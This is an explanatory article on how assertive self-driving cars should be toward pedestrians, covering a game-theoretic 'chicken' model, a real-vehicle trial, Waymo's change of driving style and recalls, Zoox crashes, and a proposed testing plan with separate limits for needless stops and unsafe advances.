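Suppose a turn lasts two seconds, so that slowing for one turn costs a second, and a collision costs each party the equivalent of 100 seconds. If exactly one party slows, the other goes first and the contest is over. Let c(n) be the expected cost to each when both are n squares away, and let s be the chance that the other party slows. Then

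cost of continuing = (1 − s) c(n − 2)

cost of slowing = 1 + s c(n − 1)

The two costs are equal when

s = (c(n − 2) − 1) / (c(n − 2) + c(n − 1))

At one square away, the two collide if both continue or if both slow, so both terms in the denominator are 100. The chance of slowing is 99/200, or about 50 per cent, and the expected loss is 50.5 seconds. At two squares, continuing together still causes a collision, but slowing together only brings them to one square away, where the expected loss is 50.5 seconds. The chance of slowing is 99/150.5, or 66 per cent. Repeating the calculation for greater distances gives the rest of the table.

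| Squares away | Chance that each slows in this turn | Expected cost to each | Chance that the contest ends in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 1.9 s | 1% |
| 8 | 49% | 3.0 s | 2% |
| 6 | 56% | 6.0 s | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 13.6 s | 13% |
| 2 | 66% | 34.2 s | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50.5 s | 50% |

Most contests end long before the last square, but Fox and colleagues show that the chance of a collision can't be zero when position is the only signal. If the car always slowed, the pedestrian would always continue, and the car would lose time in every encounter. A higher collision penalty makes collisions rarer. With a penalty of a million seconds and a start about 30 squares away, roughly one contest in a million would end in a collision.

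### The first trial with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, were the first to test the model with a real automated vehicle and people on foot. Their vehicle carried one passenger and drove at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. The volunteers had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about a third of their normal walking speed.

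Twice a second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were due to reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If they were, it picked full speed or half speed at random, using the model's probabilities for a collision cost of 100 seconds. The software also hid pedestrians from the vehicle's ordinary obstacle avoidance. The passenger held down a switch throughout and could cut the power by letting go. The volunteers knew about the switch and knew that an emergency stop would count as a failed crossing.

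The vehicle and the pedestrian were in conflict at 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of these and the vehicle in 43 per cent. Between 4 metres and 1 metre, pedestrians became more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts. Within the last metre, the model predicts that about half will give way, but almost everyone who got that close did. The vehicle hit nobody. The passenger made three emergency stops, all for people who said afterwards that they had been testing the switch and would have been less aggressive without it.

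The collision cost that best fitted the pedestrians' choices was only 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a value closer to millions of seconds in real traffic. Using 3 seconds in the worked case lowers the chance of slowing at ten squares from 38 to 4 per cent, so people with such a low collision cost keep going until they are close. The volunteers had good reason to do that, since the vehicle was barely moving and someone was ready to stop it. Camara and colleagues had similarly found that 16 people playing the game on a board cared more about saving time than about avoiding crashes.

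The fit also assumes that both parties assign the same penalty to a collision and play optimally, but the vehicle played as if a collision were as bad as losing 100 seconds. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and suggest adapting the vehicle's penalty to the people it meets.

The trial therefore supports the model's general pattern, that people give way more often as the gap closes, but it doesn't provide a value that an engineer could use on a public road. Real cars are far faster, pedestrians can stop or step around them, and several people may cross at once. The trial also didn't compare the strategy with always giving way, so it doesn't show how much waiting the strategy saves.

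### Threatening people, or only crowding them

A company that used the optimal strategy on the road would be programming its cars to drive into someone occasionally. At one collision per million contests, a fleet with 100,000 contests a day would average one collision every ten days. The victim might be a child, or someone who never saw the car and so had no chance to respond to its threat.

According to *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles*, the pedestrian yields more often under the optimal strategies when a collision would hurt them more than the vehicle. This tends to give priority to whichever party can do more damage.

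A car that picks "continue" at random and hits someone has worked as designed, whereas a driver who hits someone after misjudging a gap has made a mistake. This difference weakens one defence of the random choice, which is that pedestrians already give way to human drivers partly because those drivers pose a credible threat.

Soni and Fox discuss a milder alternative, in which the discomfort of having a vehicle come close replaces the threat of a collision. A small penalty that people feel often could serve the same purpose as a severe one that they almost never suffer. Camara and colleagues mention horns and jets of water as possible penalties. The trial offers some support, because the volunteers often let the vehicle go first although they knew that someone would stop it. However, they also wanted to avoid a failed crossing, so discomfort may not have been the only reason.

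Coming close to a person is harmless only at low speed. A vehicle 30 centimetres from someone's path takes 1.5 seconds to reach it at 0.2 metres per second, but only 0.06 seconds at 5 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a car creeping forward at 1.5 metres per second needs about 0.7 metres to stop, while one moving at 5 metres per second needs more than 5 metres.

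It makes sense to define assertiveness more narrowly than the model does, as how long a car maintains its claim to go first while it can still stop. People may eventually learn that this car always stops too, and some will take advantage of that. The resulting loss is delay, which an engineer can measure and a company can decide to accept.

### Waymo's change of driving style

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a reputation for extreme caution. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that its cars had become less cautious (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that the change was necessary to expand the service in a city as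 busy as San Francisco.

Residents disagreed about the result. One frequent passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck, but now found them as capable as a human driver. A Waymo startled a man on a pedestrian crossing when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Another resident disliked being stuck behind an overcautious car but did not fully trust the software to judge when it was safe to be less careful.

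"Assertive" covers several behaviours in these accounts. A car taking its turn at a four-way stop, or setting off as soon as a pedestrian is clear, relies on an estimate of what others will do. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a parked delivery truck, which Ludwick gave as an example of common sense, involves deciding when to break a rule. An engineer should be able to adjust these behaviours separately, because a car that hesitates too much at junctions doesn't necessarily need more freedom to cross lane markings.

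These reports contain no evidence that the new style made the cars more or less safe. Waymo said that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did, but that figure doesn't compare the cars before and after the change. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, blames the new style for incidents such as a car driving into an active police standoff, but doesn't show that it was the cause. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. Those findings justify investigating the new style, but poor detection or a wrong prediction can also cause a close call.

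### Recalls from 2025 and 2026

Waymo's school bus recall is the clearest case of a changed intent estimate making a car move when it shouldn't. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars had long had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release the software in some cars calculated that they were in the way and should move.

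Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the problem may have continued. The regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The report doesn't establish whether these later violations have the same cause.

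Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one of them concerning intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car may have dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe dropped a pedestrian's earlier positions, but neither account confirms this. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November.

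The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and like the first it appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymos entered such lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated the software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

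None of these accounts names assertiveness as the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an earlier filing on construction zones, instead says that cars could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A less assertive setting might not have prevented either fault.

#### Zoox and the costs of misprediction

A self-driving car can also crash because its software is too confident in a prediction that another car will keep moving. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, was driving in Las Vegas when a passenger car slowly approached from the side. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the other car would continue, so it slowed and steered right. The other car stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. Nobody was injured. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and updated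 their software.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 miles per hour. The robotaxi had tried to avoid a conflict, so it is unclear whether making it more willing to give way would have helped. A contingency plan that also allowed for the other car stopping might have helped.

Needless braking is also dangerous. Another Zoox filing with NHTSA describes a crash in Las Vegas in April 2024. A test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. A test that counted only failures to yield would have rated this braking as cautious.

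### A plan for testing the setting

An engineer needs to test a proposed setting with people who behave in different ways. The plan below combines methods from the studies above with illustrative limits, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Person | What they do | What the car should do | Fault to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Stops at the kerb and stays there | Go without stopping | Needless stop |
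| Insisting | Steps out and keeps walking | Give way early and stay stopped | Unsafe advance, or a withdrawn offer to yield |
| Undecided | Starts, stops and steps back | Slow down and make one clear offer | Repeated switching, or a standoff |
| Distracted | Walks out at a steady pace without looking | Give way, whatever the setting | Unsafe advance |

Testing with distracted people checks the whole approach. If making the car more assertive brings it closer to people who aren't looking, the car is relying on a signal they can't receive.

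Each type should include children and older people. In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) tested a simulated car that adjusted its braking margins to a pedestrian's estimated age. This reduced conflicts by 60 per cent for children and 54.5 per cent for older people, compared with using the same margins for everyone.

#### Two separate limits

An unsafe advance is any movement that leaves the car unable to stop before a place the person could reach, even if no collision follows. A needless stop is stopping or braking hard when the person has clearly given way and the path is free. Each needs its own limit, because in a combined score enough saved time could make up for an unsafe advance. For example, a setting that saves 5 seconds in each of 1,000 encounters but adds one unsafe advance would still improve the score if the advance counted as 1,000 lost seconds.

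Pu and colleagues report such quantities separately. Over 200 simulated cases, their system reduced false alarms from 7.4 to 2.8 per cent, the average time to get through an intersection from 13.5 to 11.8 seconds, and the number of conflicts from 124 to 33. The car became quicker and safer because it estimated people's intentions better. Changing the threshold alone could not have produced this improvement. These are simulation results, so the size of the gain on a real street is uncertain.

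#### Sweeping the setting

The engineer then runs the same encounters at several levels of assertiveness. One way to set the level is through the belief that a person will yield, above which the car goes first. Suppose the limits are 15 needless stops per 100 encounters with yielding people and 10 unsafe advances per 100,000 encounters of all kinds. These invented results show how to read a sweep:

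| Belief needed to go | Needless stops per 100 | Unsafe advances per 100,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 30 | 1 | Too timid |
| 0.99 | 12 | 4 | Passes both limits |
| 0.95 | 6 | 15 | Unsafe |
| 0.90 | 4 | 60 | Unsafe |

If no setting passes both limits, the engineer should improve the intent estimate, lower the car's speed or keep the car off that kind of street. The engineer should not relax the safety limit to get a pass, because the setting is meant to satisfy both limits at once.

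Showing that a car meets the safety limit takes a great deal of testing. If it makes no unsafe advances in N independent encounters, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of unsafe advances is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 10 per 100,000 therefore takes 30,000 encounters without an unsafe advance. At two minutes each, about as long as the slower crossings in Soni and Fox's trial, that is 1,000 hours. Most of this testing has to happen in simulation, with enough trials on a closed course to check that the simulated people react as real ones do. Recordings of pedestrians can't replace these tests because the recorded people don't react to the car.

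The sweep needs repeating after any change to prediction, even if the assertiveness setting stays the same, because such a change led to Waymo's school-bus fault.

#### Looking for exploitation

A single encounter can't show whether people will learn to take advantage of a car. The same people need to meet it many times over several weeks, preferably on their normal routes. The engineer then compares the first and last weeks to see whether people step out in front of the car more often or accept smaller gaps. A second group that meets a car with a more assertive setting helps separate learning about this car from getting used to automated cars in general.

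In Soni and Fox's trial, the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. This kept the contests even and would have hidden much of any trend in the results. A test for exploitation should keep the starting positions fixed or choose them at random.

The engineer needs about 170 independent encounters in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of encounters where the pedestrian goes first. Repeated encounters with one person aren't independent, so the real number is higher. If exploitation appears, the engineer should compare the delay with the limit on waiting before making the car more assertive, because a few people stepping out for fun may do less harm than a setting that frightens everyone else.

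#### Ending a standoff

Even with a well-chosen setting, both parties will sometimes wait for each other. The car then needs a timed sequence of steps, each used only once, so that it doesn't repeatedly edge forward and retreat as the Cybercab in Austin did. The times below are starting points for tests.

| Time since both stopped | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 s | Stays still, so that the person can go |
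| 5 to 10 s | Shows that it is about to move, then creeps forward if the way is clear, always able to stop |
| 10 to 20 s | If the person starts to move, stops and waits until they have passed |
| 20 s | Takes another route or backs into a free space, if either is safe |
| 30 s | Asks remote staff for help and shows that it will not move until it has an answer or the way is clear |

Two cars that follow the same timetable could creep forward together, so each should add a random delay of a second or two. Each car also needs a safe default, such as staying where it is with its hazard lights on, in case remote staff are too busy to answer.

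The timer must not run when the car has been told to stop. A flashing school bus, an officer's raised hand or a line of cones is still as binding after 30 seconds, and so is the fact that the car is in someone's way. In one test, an officer should stop the car and then be hidden by a passing van for ten seconds. The car passes the test if it stays stopped until the officer reappears and gives a new signal.
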